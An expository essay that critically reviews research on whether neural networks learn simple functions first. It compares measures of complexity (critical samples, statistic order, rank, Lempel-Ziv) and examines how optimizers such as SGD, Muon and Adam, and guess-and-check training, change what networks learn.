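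Hacohen and colleagues don't settle what makes an image easy, but they found that the same image can be easy in one dataset and hard in another. This fits the prevalence explanation, but it would also fit an explanation based on simplicity, since the simplest rule that separates dogs from cats may differ from the simplest rule that separates dogs from wolves. Deciding between the two explanations requires a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on learning order.

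### Counting inputs near a decision boundary

Arpit and colleagues also used such a measure. A critical sample is an input that has another input close by to which the network gives a different answer. For a network that predicts the label f(x), an image x is critical if there is some x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and |xᵢ′ − xᵢ| ≤ r for every pixel i

The critical sample ratio is the fraction of images in a set that are critical. Arpit and colleagues set r to 0.3 on a 0-to-255 pixel scale, so x and x′ look identical to a person.

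Suppose the inputs are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 100 and r is 1. If the network's answer switches once, the inputs within 1 of the switch are critical, which is 2% of them. If it switches ten times, at well-separated points, 20% are critical. The calculation uses neither the true labels nor the time at which the network learned anything, so the ratio is an independent measure of complexity. The search for x′ can fail, so the measured value is a lower bound.

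The ratio rose gradually over the epochs on images held out from training, then levelled off. It was higher for networks trained on noise images or random labels than for networks trained on real data. The ratio could have fallen instead, as it would for the backwards learner described earlier when it replaces its lookup table with the rule.

Part of the rise is unsurprising. A function that gives every image the same answer has a ratio of zero, so if a network starts near such a function, its ratio almost inevitably rises as it learns to tell the classes apart. Runs in which Arpit and colleagues randomised between 20% and 80% of the training labels are more informative. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training data, and the ratio then increased sharply as the network fitted the random labels. The network therefore learned the real pattern before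 it fitted the random labels, and the function it had learned by that point was simpler by a measure that does not depend on learning order.

Simplicity may not be the reason gradient descent fits the real pattern before the random labels. Thousands of examples support the pattern, while only one example supports each random label. A learner that favoured whatever most examples had in common would also fit the pattern first.

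The ratio is also limited as a measure of complexity because it depends on where the images lie as well as on the shape of the boundary. A contorted boundary produces no critical samples if it is far from every image, even if a straight one close to many images produces a lot of them. When Arpit and colleagues calculated the ratio on the training images, it rose and then fell. They explain that training keeps pushing the boundary away from those images even after the network classifies them correctly. By this measure, the function keeps getting more complex or eventually gets simpler, depending on which images one uses.

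Finally, the ratio describes a whole function rather than the single examples that are called "easy". Arpit and colleagues didn't test whether the examples that networks fit in the first epoch are the ones that a low-ratio function can classify correctly. Their independent measure therefore supports the claim that functions grow more complex, but not the conjecture about why some examples are easy.

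### Crediting early success to a simpler classifier

Nakkiran and colleagues compared the partly trained network directly with a linear classifier at the step when the network first performed as well as the classifier. To calculate the share of the network's success that the linear classifier accounts for, they divided the performance correlation between the two by all the information that the network's predictions carry about the labels.

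Any two classifiers that are often right will agree on many images, so the share needs a baseline. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the linear classifier with a null classifier, which gives the correct label with a certain probability and otherwise guesses. They set the probability so that the null classifier was exactly as informative as the linear one. Their appendix contains these results:

| Task | Accuracy of best linear classifier | Share explained by linear classifier | Share explained by null classifier |
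|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, animals or objects | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, first five classes or last five | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Artificial data with a wavy boundary | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

In the main text, Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the figures 0.80 and 0.31 to the task of separating the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. The appendix attributes them to separating animals from objects, which fits the arithmetic better. If two classifiers are each right on 58% of images and make their errors independently, they agree on only 51% of images, and the null classifier's share is about 0.03. At 75% accuracy, the share is 0.24. A figure of 0.31 is therefore plausible for animals and objects but far too high for the first five classes against the last five.

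The comparison is not circular, because the null classifier could have done just as well as the linear one. But the null classifier is a weak baseline because it makes its errors at random, whereas classifiers trained on the same photographs tend to fail on the same unusual pictures. A complex classifier with 75% accuracy might therefore account for as much of the network's early success as the linear one does. To establish their conclusion that early learning is biased specifically towards linear functions, Nakkiran and colleagues would also have to show that the linear classifier accounts for more of that success than such a complex classifier does.

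The task with the largest gap has another weakness. Many linear classifiers separate the first five classes from the last five about equally well, so Nakkiran and colleagues trained one to reproduce the network's predictions at the step in question. They didn't fit the null classifier this way, so some of the gap between 0.74 and 0.02 comes from the fitting. The result still isn't trivial, because they measured the agreement on test images and a linear classifier might have been unable to imitate the network at all.

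There was also very little accuracy above chance to explain. A classifier that is right 58% of the time provides about 0.02 bits of information about a one-bit label. For this task, "linear learning" describes only the stretch of training in which accuracy rises from 50% to 58%. The other three tasks don't have these problems. Each has a single best linear classifier, which Nakkiran and colleagues fitted to the true labels and which is right at least 75% of the time.

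To follow learning beyond the linear stage, they trained an 18-layer network to over 90% accuracy on the same task and compared it with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. The two-layer network accounted for 0.68 of the large network's success at the corresponding step, against 0.20 for a null classifier. The shares were 0.72 and 0.31 for four layers, and 0.72 and 0.40 for six. The gap narrowed from 0.48 to 0.32 as the small networks became more accurate, because the null classifier's share rose much faster than theirs.

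The number of layers is an independent measure of an architecture, but it doesn't determine which function the network computes. Nakkiran and colleagues trained the small networks by gradient descent on labels from the finished 18-layer network, so gradient descent determined which of the many available six-layer functions was learned. If gradient descent favours some kind of function that nobody has measured, it could do so in small and large networks alike. The small and large networks would then overlap even if the functions they shared were not especially simple.

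### Means, covariances and higher-order statistics

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) measure the complexity of the information a network uses instead of the complexity of the function it computes. The first-order statistics of a class of images are the average values of its pixels. The second-order statistics are the covariances, which describe how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels. Refinetti and colleagues conjecture that networks use statistics of increasing order as training progresses.

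The order of a statistic does not depend on training, and it corresponds to complexity in one sense, because there are more distinct statistics at higher orders. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so each class has 3,072 means, about 4.7 million distinct variances and covariances, and about 4.8 billion distinct third-order statistics.

Refinetti and colleagues first studied a single artificial neuron, which can only divide its inputs with a flat cut. Early in training, its weights pointed along m, the difference between the means of the two classes. The weights then turned towards Σ⁻¹m, where Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes. If m is (1, 1) and the two inputs are uncorrelated and have variances 4 and 1, the new direction is (0.25, 1), so the neuron relies mostly on the less variable input. Finally, fourth-order statistics turned the cut towards the best possible position.

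The neuron's function never became more complex. Its boundary was a single flat piece throughout, so Shah and colleagues' count of linear pieces would stay at one while the order of the statistics rose. "Networks learn simple things first" is therefore true of this run by only one of these two independent measures.

For deep networks, Refinetti and colleagues made imitations of CIFAR-10. The simplest consisted of random images with the same means and covariances as each real class but no higher-order structure. Two more realistic versions used images from generative networks, which produce new images resembling their training data. They trained a ResNet-18 on each imitation and tested it on real photographs. The network trained on the random images did as well as one trained on the real data for about 50 steps. The networks trained on the other two imitations did so for about 1,000 and 2,000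 steps.

The 50-step match is the most telling result, because if the network had used higher-order statistics from the start, images without them should have been a poor substitute immediately. The match probably isn't just an effect of random starting weights, because a network already trained on ImageNet also went through the stages in order, only faster.

The longer matches are harder to interpret, because an imitation that is closer to the real data in every respect should keep pace for longer whatever the learner's biases. The two realistic imitations also don't correspond to particular orders of statistics. No distribution has, for example, the correct third-order statistics and nothing of higher order, so Refinetti and colleagues could not build an imitation for each order. They judged which of the two was more accurate partly by how well a ResNet-18 performed after training on each,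 so this part of the ranking depends on a trained network.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones. In one test, they gave images from one class the low-order statistics of another while changing the images as little as possible. For a single pixel, the alteration is

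new value = μ_B + (σ_B/σ_A)(old value − μ_A)

where μ and σ are the pixel's mean and standard deviation in the original class A and the target class B. Suppose a pixel has a mean of 180 and a standard deviation of 20 in pictures of aeroplanes, and a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 40 in pictures of trucks. A value of 200 in an aeroplane picture then becomes 160. The full version adjusts all the pixels together, so that the covariances match as well.

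Belrose and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images of one class to match the low-order statistics of another, the target class. After about 1,000 training steps, one family of networks assigned over 40% of the altered images to the target class. A network that ignored the alteration would still answer with the original class, such as "aeroplane", and would choose the target class much less than 10% of the time. In another test, the researchers generated images that had the right low-order statistics but were otherwise as random as possible. To a person, the random CIFAR-10 images look nothing like aeroplanes or trucks. Accuracy on images with only the right first-order statistics peaked earlier and lower than accuracy on images that also had the right covariances.

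These tests are stronger evidence than a shared learning order because Belrose and colleagues changed the statistics themselves and observed how the network's answers changed. The results support the learning-order claim but count against extending it to the finished networks, which no longer relied on low-order statistics in the way the early ones had. Late in training, accuracy on the altered images often fell below the 10% expected from guessing.

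This doesn't contradict Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that networks retain what the early classifier got right, because the study measured retention on real images. A network can keep classifying the same photographs correctly while coming to rely on different information in them. Retention therefore doesn't show that the network still uses the simple function that produced the early answers.

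Low-order statistics may also come first because they carry the strongest signal. Belrose and colleagues found that their networks never did better than guessing on first-order imitations of photographs of house numbers. They suggest that fonts, colours and backgrounds vary so much that average pixel values are barely related to the digit, which would leave almost no first-order signal to learn. The tests on CIFAR-10 don't separate a preference for low-order statistics from a preference for strong signals, because none of them sets a weak low-order cue against a strong high-order one.

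Belrose and colleagues' own explanation doesn't require a preference for simplicity either. If the loss changes smoothly with the input, its average over the data is a sum of terms, one for each order of statistic. For a single pixel x with mean μ, the sum begins

average L(x) = L(μ) + L″(μ)/2 × variance + L‴(μ)/6 × third moment + …

The divisors grow quickly (2, 6, 24, 120), so higher-order statistics should contribute little at first, unless the corresponding derivatives of the loss are large. Training then enlarges some of those derivatives. Belrose and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proof. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) showed that language models similarly learn interactions among a few words before interactions among many.

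In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) show that the order of a statistic doesn't determine how long a network takes to learn it. They describe an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). In images whose statistics are the same everywhere in the frame, the amplitudes determine the covariances, while the phases carry only higher-order information, such as where the edges are.

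Small networks were trained to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace, then tested on images whose phases had been swapped between the classes. Once the networks began to improve, they did about equally well on normal and swapped images for a time, so they were using only the amplitudes. Later, they did worse on the swapped images, which shows they had begun to use the phases. People rely mainly on phases, so a picture with the amplitudes of a snake and the phases of a bird looks to us like a noisy bird.

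Ricci and colleagues then analysed a single neuron on artificial data in which the two classes differ only in their phases, so the signal first appears in the fourth-order statistics. They proved that if the inputs have N dimensions and vary equally in all directions, the neuron needs more than about N³ training steps to begin to find the signal. If the amplitudes instead decline with frequency, as they do in natural images, the number can fall to roughly N, apart from logarithmic factors. With 1,000 dimensions, that is a drop from about a billion steps to several thousand, even though the amplitudes don't help to distinguish the classes and the signal is of the same order in both cases.

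## Experiments that change the optimizer

The most direct way to test whether an order-based ranking depends on the optimizer is to train the same network on the same data with a different update rule. Researchers have done this with Muon and Adam, two widely used alternatives to plain gradient descent.

### Muon and the reversed order

For each layer of a network, the gradient of the loss is a matrix G with the same shape as the layer's weights. Its singular value decomposition is G = USVᵀ, where S contains the singular values. Gradient descent with learning rate η subtracts ηG from the weights, so it moves them furthest along the components with the largest singular values. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, subtracts an approximation of ηUVᵀ instead, which replaces every nonzero singular value of G with one. If G has singular values 4 and 0.01, gradient descent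 moves the weights 400 times as far along the first component as along the second, while Muon moves them roughly equally far along both.

Muon approximates this step and applies it to momentum, a running sum of recent gradients. Theorists mostly study a simplified version called spectral descent, which uses only the current gradient and computes UVᵀ exactly.

In the two-layer linear network discussed earlier, gradient flow changes a component's two weights at the rates b(λ − ab) and a(λ − ab). Spectral descent keeps only the signs of these rates, so both weights grow at a constant speed until ab reaches λ. In a suitable unit of time, the component's size θ = ab then follows

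dθ/dt = √θ, until θ = λ

The solution is √θ(t) = √θ₀ + t/2, so the component is complete at time 2(√λ − √θ₀). If both components start at 0.001, the component of strength 4 is complete at time 3.94 and the component of strength 1 at time 1.94. The weaker component finishes first, which is the reverse of the order under gradient flow.

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, proved that spectral descent learns all components at equal rates. For uncorrelated inputs and very small starting weights, a component of strength λ finishes in a time proportional to λ^(1/L) in a network of L layers. A component of strength 4 takes four times as long as one of strength 1 in one layer, twice as long in two layers and 1.4 times as long in four. Depth narrows the gap, but the weaker component still finishes first. Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in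 *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, derived the same order separately. Both derivations assume that the weights are already aligned with the components. Rhee and colleagues found that small random weights align early in training, but they support this with approximate calculations and simulations, not a full proof.

Networks may learn typical images first because many similar examples add up to a large gradient. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues give a relevant example in which three classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data. Gradient descent learns the component for the most common class fastest. Spectral descent reverses this order. With a step size of 0.01, their formula for a one-layer network gives a finishing time of about 62 steps for the rarest class and 80 for the most common. The order changes because the spectral update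 doesn't depend on how many examples support each rule, not because the rule for the rarest class has become simpler.

### When a component counts as learned

Under spectral descent, the two components grow along the same curve until the weaker one is fully learned. Both reach a size of 0.5 at time 1.35, so neither comes first by that measure. The weaker one finishes first only because its final size is smaller.

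| A component counts as learned when it reaches | Gradient flow, strength 4 | Gradient flow, strength 1 | Spectral descent, strength 4 | Spectral descent, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A size of 0.5 | 1.59 | 6.91 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Half its final size | 2.07 | 6.91 | 2.77 | 1.35 |
| Its final size | never exactly | never exactly | 3.94 | 1.94 |

The two methods use different units of time, so only comparisons within a method are meaningful. Gradient flow learns the stronger component first by each of the first two standards. Spectral descent learns both components at the same time by the first standard, and learns the weaker one first by the other two.

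A fourth standard is how much each component's growth has reduced the error. By time 1.35, the reduction is 1.87 for the stronger component and 0.37 for the weaker one, so by this standard spectral descent has learned more of the stronger component. The order-based definition doesn't specify which standard to use, and here the choice determines which component counts as simpler.

With a fixed step size, learning can be called "complete" only within some tolerance. Rhee and colleagues point out that Muon's updates don't shrink near the solution, so each component keeps jumping back and forth across its target. It settles only if the step size is gradually reduced.

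### Measuring the bias by rank

In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath conclude that Muon loses the simplicity bias of gradient descent. They can conclude this because they measure complexity by rank. At time 1.94 under spectral descent, both components have size 1, so the network computes a rank-two map with an error of 4.5. A rank-one map containing only the stronger component would be simpler and fit better, with an error of 0.5. Gradient flow, by contrast, passes close to that map.

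If "simple" means whatever an optimizer learns first, every optimizer must have a simplicity bias. Muon completes the weaker component first, so if learning a component means completing it, the weaker component is the simple one under Muon. Muon then learns simple things first just as reliably as gradient descent does.

Measuring the spacing of learning times doesn't solve this problem. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) divide each feature's learning time by the total to get shares pᵢ, then calculate the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. The entropy is higher when the times are more even, which they interpret as a weaker simplicity bias. They compare gradient descent with sharpness-aware minimization, which calculates each gradient after shifting the weights slightly in a direction that increases the loss. For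 a simplified attention model early in training, they prove that sharpness-aware minimization gives the higher entropy.

The formula gives 0.78 bits for gradient flow and 0.91 for spectral descent when applied to the half-learned times in the table. But if gradient flow had learned the weaker component at time 2.07 and the stronger at 6.91, its score would still be 0.78, because the entropy measures how uneven the times are, regardless of which feature was learned first. Gangavarapu and colleagues rank their features separately, but they call a feature "easiest" if it has the largest eigenvalue, which measures its strength in the data.

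Their experiments show that learning times can be useful even if we don't call what is learned first "simple". The researchers briefly trained a language model with 70 million parameters on mathematics problems and marked about 38% of the examples as hard, based on how the loss on each example changed. Duplicating those examples improved the accuracy of larger models, by up to 18% in relative terms, whether the larger models were fine-tuned with Muon or a variant of Adam. In a comparison on one model, duplicating easy examples instead lowered accuracy. This is a real finding, because the definition of learning time doesn't guarantee that a ranking from one small model will help other models and optimizers. But it doesn't establish that the hard examples require more complex functions.

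### When several functions fit

In the linear network, gradient flow and spectral descent learn in different orders but end at the same function. When several functions fit the training data, the optimizer can also affect which one the network learns. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers should therefore judge optimizers by the solutions they find as well as by their speed.

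Dragutinović and colleagues compared SGD with spectral descent on a task with seven input sources and seven output channels. Each source represents the numbers 1 to 4 in a different way, and all the channels should give the same answer for a given number. The network has a separate encoder for each source, a separate decoder for each channel and one shared layer between them. They trained it on only 14 of the 49 possible pairings of source and channel. Both optimizers fitted those 14 pairings perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right answers for the other 35, while the spectral descent network generally didn't.

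The shared layer had a rank of about 4 after SGD and a much higher effective rank after spectral descent. This is evidence about the final-function claim, because both networks fit the training data and calculating rank doesn't require knowing the learning order. The proposed explanation still involves signal strength. Under gradient descent, a solution shared by many pairings grows faster because each pairing contributes to its gradient, and spectral descent removes that advantage.

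Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar but more fragile result in transformers. They trained small transformers to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested them on steps of −2. The model trained with SGD did nearly as well on the new step as on steps of 2, while the model trained with Muon did poorly. But SGD lost this advantage when they added ordinary transformer parts, such as layer normalisation or extra nonlinear layers, and when they changed the loss function.

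### A handwritten digit and a single pixel

In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on images that each contained a handwritten digit and one added bright pixel. The pixel was in one of ten positions, depending on the digit, so the network could classify an image by the digit's shape or the pixel's position. They used either SGD or Muon for ten passes through the data, with momentum and batches of 64 images in both cases.

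They then removed the pixel from some test images and moved it to the position for a different digit in others. The SGD network relied on the handwriting for much longer than the Muon network. Its accuracy on images without the pixel peaked before it fell behind its ordinary test accuracy, whereas the Muon network's two accuracies separated earlier. When the two cues conflicted at the end of training, the SGD network followed the handwriting more often, and the Muon network followed the pixel more often. Extending training to 100 passes didn't change this result for SGD.

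The pixel rule is far simpler by description length. A program for it needs only ten positions and the digit for each, while a program for reading handwriting must handle thousands of ways of drawing the digits. SGD nevertheless favoured the longer rule.

The result also depended on the pixel's intensity, with SGD reaching a higher peak accuracy than Muon on images that contained only the handwriting when the pixel was faint, and Muon doing better when it was bright enough. If all ten digits are equally common, the covariance between a pixel and the label for its digit is 0.09 times the pixel's intensity. Doubling the intensity doubles this covariance but doesn't change the length of the rule, as in the earlier experiments that amplified a feature.

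Dragutinović and colleagues use "simple" in two senses. They call spurious features, which predict the label in training but not elsewhere, "simpler" features, and give the pixel as an example. Yet when the pixel is faint, SGD relies on the handwriting for longer, which they attribute to its simplicity bias. Both statements can be true only if "simple" means having a short rule when applied to the pixel and providing the dominant signal when applied to the handwriting. The second sense explains why brightness matters. But they infer which signal is dominant from the network's behaviour, so a stronger test would calculate the strength of both signals from the images before training.

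In a similar experiment, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues did examine the data independently of any training run. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched digit in 99% of the training images. The eigenvalues of the images' moment matrices showed that colour was the dominant component and digit shape was weaker. Muon improved earlier than two comparison optimizers on test images with misleading colours.

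Models trained with Muon therefore relied less on the misleading cue in the colour experiment and more on the one in the faint-pixel experiment. Signal strength can explain this difference, because Muon reduces the head start of whichever signal is stronger. Both cues have short rules, so rule length can't explain it.

### Small batches and Muon

The optimizer alone doesn't determine the learning order either. Jacobs and Burkholz found that Muon learns components one by one when each gradient is computed from very few examples.

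Spectral descent keeps only the sign of each slope, but noise can flip the sign, especially when the slope is small. Suppose two components have true slopes of 4 and 1, and batch noise has a standard deviation of 10. The noisy slope has the correct sign about 66% of the time for the first component and 54% for the second. The average signs are 0.31 and 0.08, so the first component grows almost four times as fast. Without noise, both signs would always be correct and the components would grow equally fast.

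For strong noise, Jacobs and Burkholz derive the approximate equation

dθ/dt = √θ(λ − θ)

Starting from 0.001, the component of strength 4 is half learned at time 0.87 and the component of strength 1 at time 1.70. The stronger component is again learned first, but when it is half learned, the weaker one has reached 19% of its final size, compared with less than 1% under gradient flow. The equation therefore restores the order but does not fully restore one-by-one learning. Jacobs and Burkholz acknowledge this and suggest that their model of the noise may be too simple. In their simulations of the corresponding equation for 20 layers, the components were learned one by one.

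In actual training runs, two layers were enough for batch size to change how spectral descent learned. A linear network trained on 2,000 examples of a target with five components learned the components in parallel when spectral descent used all the examples at each step, and one by one when it used a single example. The pattern persisted with momentum.

Batch size can also change the final function. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a model with 100 coefficients on 40 examples, so many combinations of coefficients fit the data. The target had only five nonzero coefficients. Each coefficient in the model was the product of 20 weights, and they used sign descent, the form that spectral descent takes in such a model. Full-batch training reached a low loss but found a solution with many nonzero coefficients, while training on one example per step recovered the target. The number of nonzero coefficients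 is an independent measure of complexity, so this result is evidence that small-batch training favors simpler final functions.

The evidence from larger models is weaker. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a language model with 162 million parameters and added up the effective ranks of its weight matrices. Quadrupling the batch size raised the total by 0.6%, from 42,928 to 43,182, and by 0.3% when they also increased the step size. Every run used the same amount of text, so the runs with larger batches also took fewer steps. In an image model, the effective rank of one part of the attention calculation rose by about 42% across the range of batch sizes. Effective rank describes a model's weights, so it is only indirect evidence about the complexity of the function they compute.

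Small batches do not always restore one-by-one learning. Dragutinović and colleagues used 64 images per step in the pixel experiment and 14 examples per step in the experiment with seven sources, and both results still differed from those of SGD. In Jacobs and Burkholz's theory, the outcome depends on the size of the noise relative to the gradient, which batch size alone doesn't determine.

### Adam and straight boundaries

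Adam adjusts the step size separately for each weight. It keeps running averages of the weight's slope and squared slope, then divides the first by the square root of the second. Without the averaging, only the sign of the slope would remain, so a weight with a slope of 0.01 would move as far as one with a slope of 4. Adam therefore also reduces the advantage of strong signals, but for individual weights rather than the components of a matrix.

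In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks to classify points in a plane, using either gradient descent or Adam. One class formed a cluster on the left, and the other formed two clusters on the right, one above the other. The best boundary bends around the left-hand cluster. The network trained with gradient descent learned a straight vertical boundary that used only the horizontal position, while the one trained with Adam learned a bent boundary that used both coordinates.

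They proved this difference for gradient flow and for Adam without averaging, assuming unlimited data, fixed output weights and a simplified loss. For very wide networks, the two boundaries correspond to the rules

gradient flow: positive class if x₁ > 0

Adam without averaging: positive class if 3x₁ + |x₂| > 0

The first boundary has one linear piece and the second has two, so gradient descent learns the simpler function by a measure that doesn't involve learning order. The bent boundary can be more accurate, so the comparison isn't quite between functions that fit equally well. In one experiment with 5,000 training points and Adam averaging over many more steps than is usual in practice, the two networks had similar training losses, but the network trained with Adam was 0.32 percentage points more accurate on new points.

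Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues also trained networks with SGD and Adam to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and twos. The zeros had a small red patch in the corner and the other digits a green one. When the researchers swapped the colours in the test images, the SGD network was right 66.6% of the time and the Adam network 86%. They also trained a linear classifier, whose answers matched the SGD network's on 95.5% of the images and the Adam network's on 84%. They interpret the lower agreement as a sign that the Adam network's decision boundary is more complex.

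Most of that gap follows from the accuracies alone. With two classes, the accuracies of two classifiers can't differ by more than the share of images on which they disagree. The linear classifier disagreed with the SGD network on 4.5% of images, so its accuracy was at most 71.1%. The Adam network's accuracy was 86%, so it had to disagree with the linear classifier on at least 14.9% of images. They could therefore agree on at most 85.1%, barely more than the observed 84%. A different linear classifier that gave less weight to the patch could also have disagreed with the first this often, so the low agreement doesn't show that Adam's boundary is nonlinear.

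Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues also trained networks on a dataset with two features known to differ in complexity. The label depends on eight bits, while a ninth bit usually matches it. Adam reached 97.9% accuracy on test data, compared with 89.6% for SGD. They then retrained the last layer of each network to recover the eight-bit rule. The retrained network's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the rule for Adam and 0.51 for SGD.

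SGD learned less of the rule that takes more bits to compute. But the ninth bit is also the strongest single signal. The most informative of the eight bits in the true rule has a correlation of only 0.27 with the label, about a third of the ninth bit's. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether SGD relied on the ninth bit because it is simple or because it is strongly correlated with the label.

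## Experiments that change the architecture or leave out gradient descent

SGD, Adam and Muon all follow gradients, so comparing them can't show whether gradient descent causes the preference for simple functions. A network computes some function even before training, when its weights are random. If networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, then it is wrong to attribute the preference to gradient descent. An untrained network also has no learning order, so calling its function simple requires a measure of simplicity other than what is learned first.

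### Functions from random weights

Random weights can favour some functions over others even in a single artificial neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1. Suppose the neuron outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise, and we draw w₁, w₂ and b uniformly between −1 and 1. The neuron then outputs 0 for every input 27.1% of the time. It computes "and", which is 1 only when both inputs are 1, 2.1% of the time. The parameter-function map therefore sends 13 times as much of the weight space to the constant function as to "and".

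In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis looked for the same effect in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. There are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) functions that give a yes-or-no output for seven such inputs. The network can probably compute almost all of them, since it learned each of 1,000 randomly chosen functions perfectly.

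They drew 100 million random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. If all the functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one of them twice would be about 1.5 × 10⁻²³. In fact, some functions appeared again and again. Valle Pérez and colleagues scored the functions by Lempel-Ziv complexity and found that probability fell steeply as complexity rose, roughly within a practical version of the Levin bound:

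P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the Lempel-Ziv complexity and, for this network, a is about 0.38 and b about 0. Adding 50 to a function's complexity lowers the bound by a factor of about 500,000. Other measures gave the same pattern, including the length of the shortest Boolean formula for the function and the critical sample ratio. All of these can be calculated from the function alone, so the result isn't circular.

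But a bias towards individual simple functions doesn't imply that a random network usually computes a simple function, because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. Suppose there are 2^K functions of complexity K, and each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K/2). Any one function of complexity 10 is then 32,768 times as probable as any one function of complexity 40. But there are 2³⁰ times as many functions of complexity 40, so a random network is 32,768 times as likely to compute a function of complexity 40 as one of complexity 10.

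Valle Pérez and colleagues also trained the network on half of the 128 possible inputs and compared it with a null learner that picks at random from all the functions that fit the training data. There are 2⁶⁴ such functions, nearly all of them close to maximum complexity. When the target was simple, the trained network found much simpler functions than the null learner did and made fewer errors on the other inputs. This is good evidence for the final-function claim, since both learners fitted the training data perfectly. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the architecture from that of training, because the null learner used neither.

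### Comparing trained networks with random ones

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tried to separate the effect of gradient descent from that of the architecture. They compared the probability that SGD ends at a function f after training on a dataset S with the probability that random weights compute f, given that they fit S. If the two are equal for every f, gradient descent is only a faster way of finding what random sampling would have found eventually.

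They treated two networks as computing the same function if both gave the same labels to a set of test examples. To estimate the first probability, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, stopping each one when it first classified all its training examples correctly. They estimated the second probability with a Gaussian process, which describes random networks in the limit of infinitely wide layers, because random weights almost never fit a realistic training set.

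The two probabilities agreed closely for several architectures on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews. They also agreed when Adam or another variant replaced SGD. The agreement is impressive because the random-sampling probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues conclude that the parameter-function map is the main source of inductive bias, while the optimizer and its settings make smaller, "second order" differences.

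The agreement could hold equally well for an architecture that favoured complex functions, so it isn't evidence of simplicity. It does support the conclusion that, to the extent that trained networks find simple functions, the architecture is enough to explain why. The complexity of the functions has to be measured separately. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues also measured it, and found that random sampling strongly favoured functions with low complexity and low error.

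The agreement also can't hold for every optimizer and task. In the experiment with seven input sources, SGD and spectral descent trained the same network on the same data and reached different functions. Random sampling doesn't involve an optimizer, so it can match at most one of those functions.

### Training by guess and check

Researchers have also trained real networks without gradients. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) trained an image network with 11 gradient methods and two non-gradient methods. All of them generalised far better than a linear model, although they differed from one another. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested gradient-free methods, including guess and check, which draws random weights until one setting classifies every training example correctly. They found that, with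 small training sets, these methods were about as accurate on new data as SGD.

The training sets have to be small because guessing is so slow. A function that labels examples by coin toss gets all 16 right once in 65,536 attempts, and all 100 right about once in 10³⁰. Networks' labels are somewhat less random than coin tosses, but the number of attempts needed still grows exponentially with the number of examples.

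Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argue that the comparison also put SGD at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues had drawn its starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, which makes the network's outputs very large. Once such a network classifies all its training examples correctly, the loss is low and the gradients are tiny, so SGD practically stops. When Peleg and Hein trained small convolutional networks on 16 handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 7, standard starting weights made SGD considerably more accurate. The accuracy of guess and check didn't change, because rescaling a layer in their ReLU networks rescales the outputs without changing the predicted label.

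Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks. Widening them made SGD more accurate but had little effect on guess and check, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made both methods less accurate, which they attribute to the architecture. SGD also produced larger margins, which reflect how far the examples lie from the decision boundary. These experiments show that gradient descent has an effect of its own, but they don't show that it favors simplicity, because Peleg and Hein measured accuracy and margins instead.

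Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied a problem where complexity can be measured independently of gradient descent, by the rank of a matrix. A network that multiplies weight matrices together has to reconstruct a low-rank matrix from fewer measurements than the matrix has entries. They proved that guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than drawing random weights and ignoring the data. Earlier theorems show that gradient descent from small weights does well on this problem.

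The effect of width is easiest to see with two linear layers. Each entry in the product of their weight matrices is a sum of random terms, one for each hidden unit. In a very wide network, the entries therefore behave like independent normal variables, and measuring some combinations of them gives no information about the rest.

Depth has the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues proved that, for linear networks with suitably normalised random weights, guess and check improves with depth until it is perfect. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so a deep linear network is biased towards low rank before any training. In this problem, the bias towards low rank comes from gradient descent when the network is wide and shallow, but it can come from the architecture when the network is deep.

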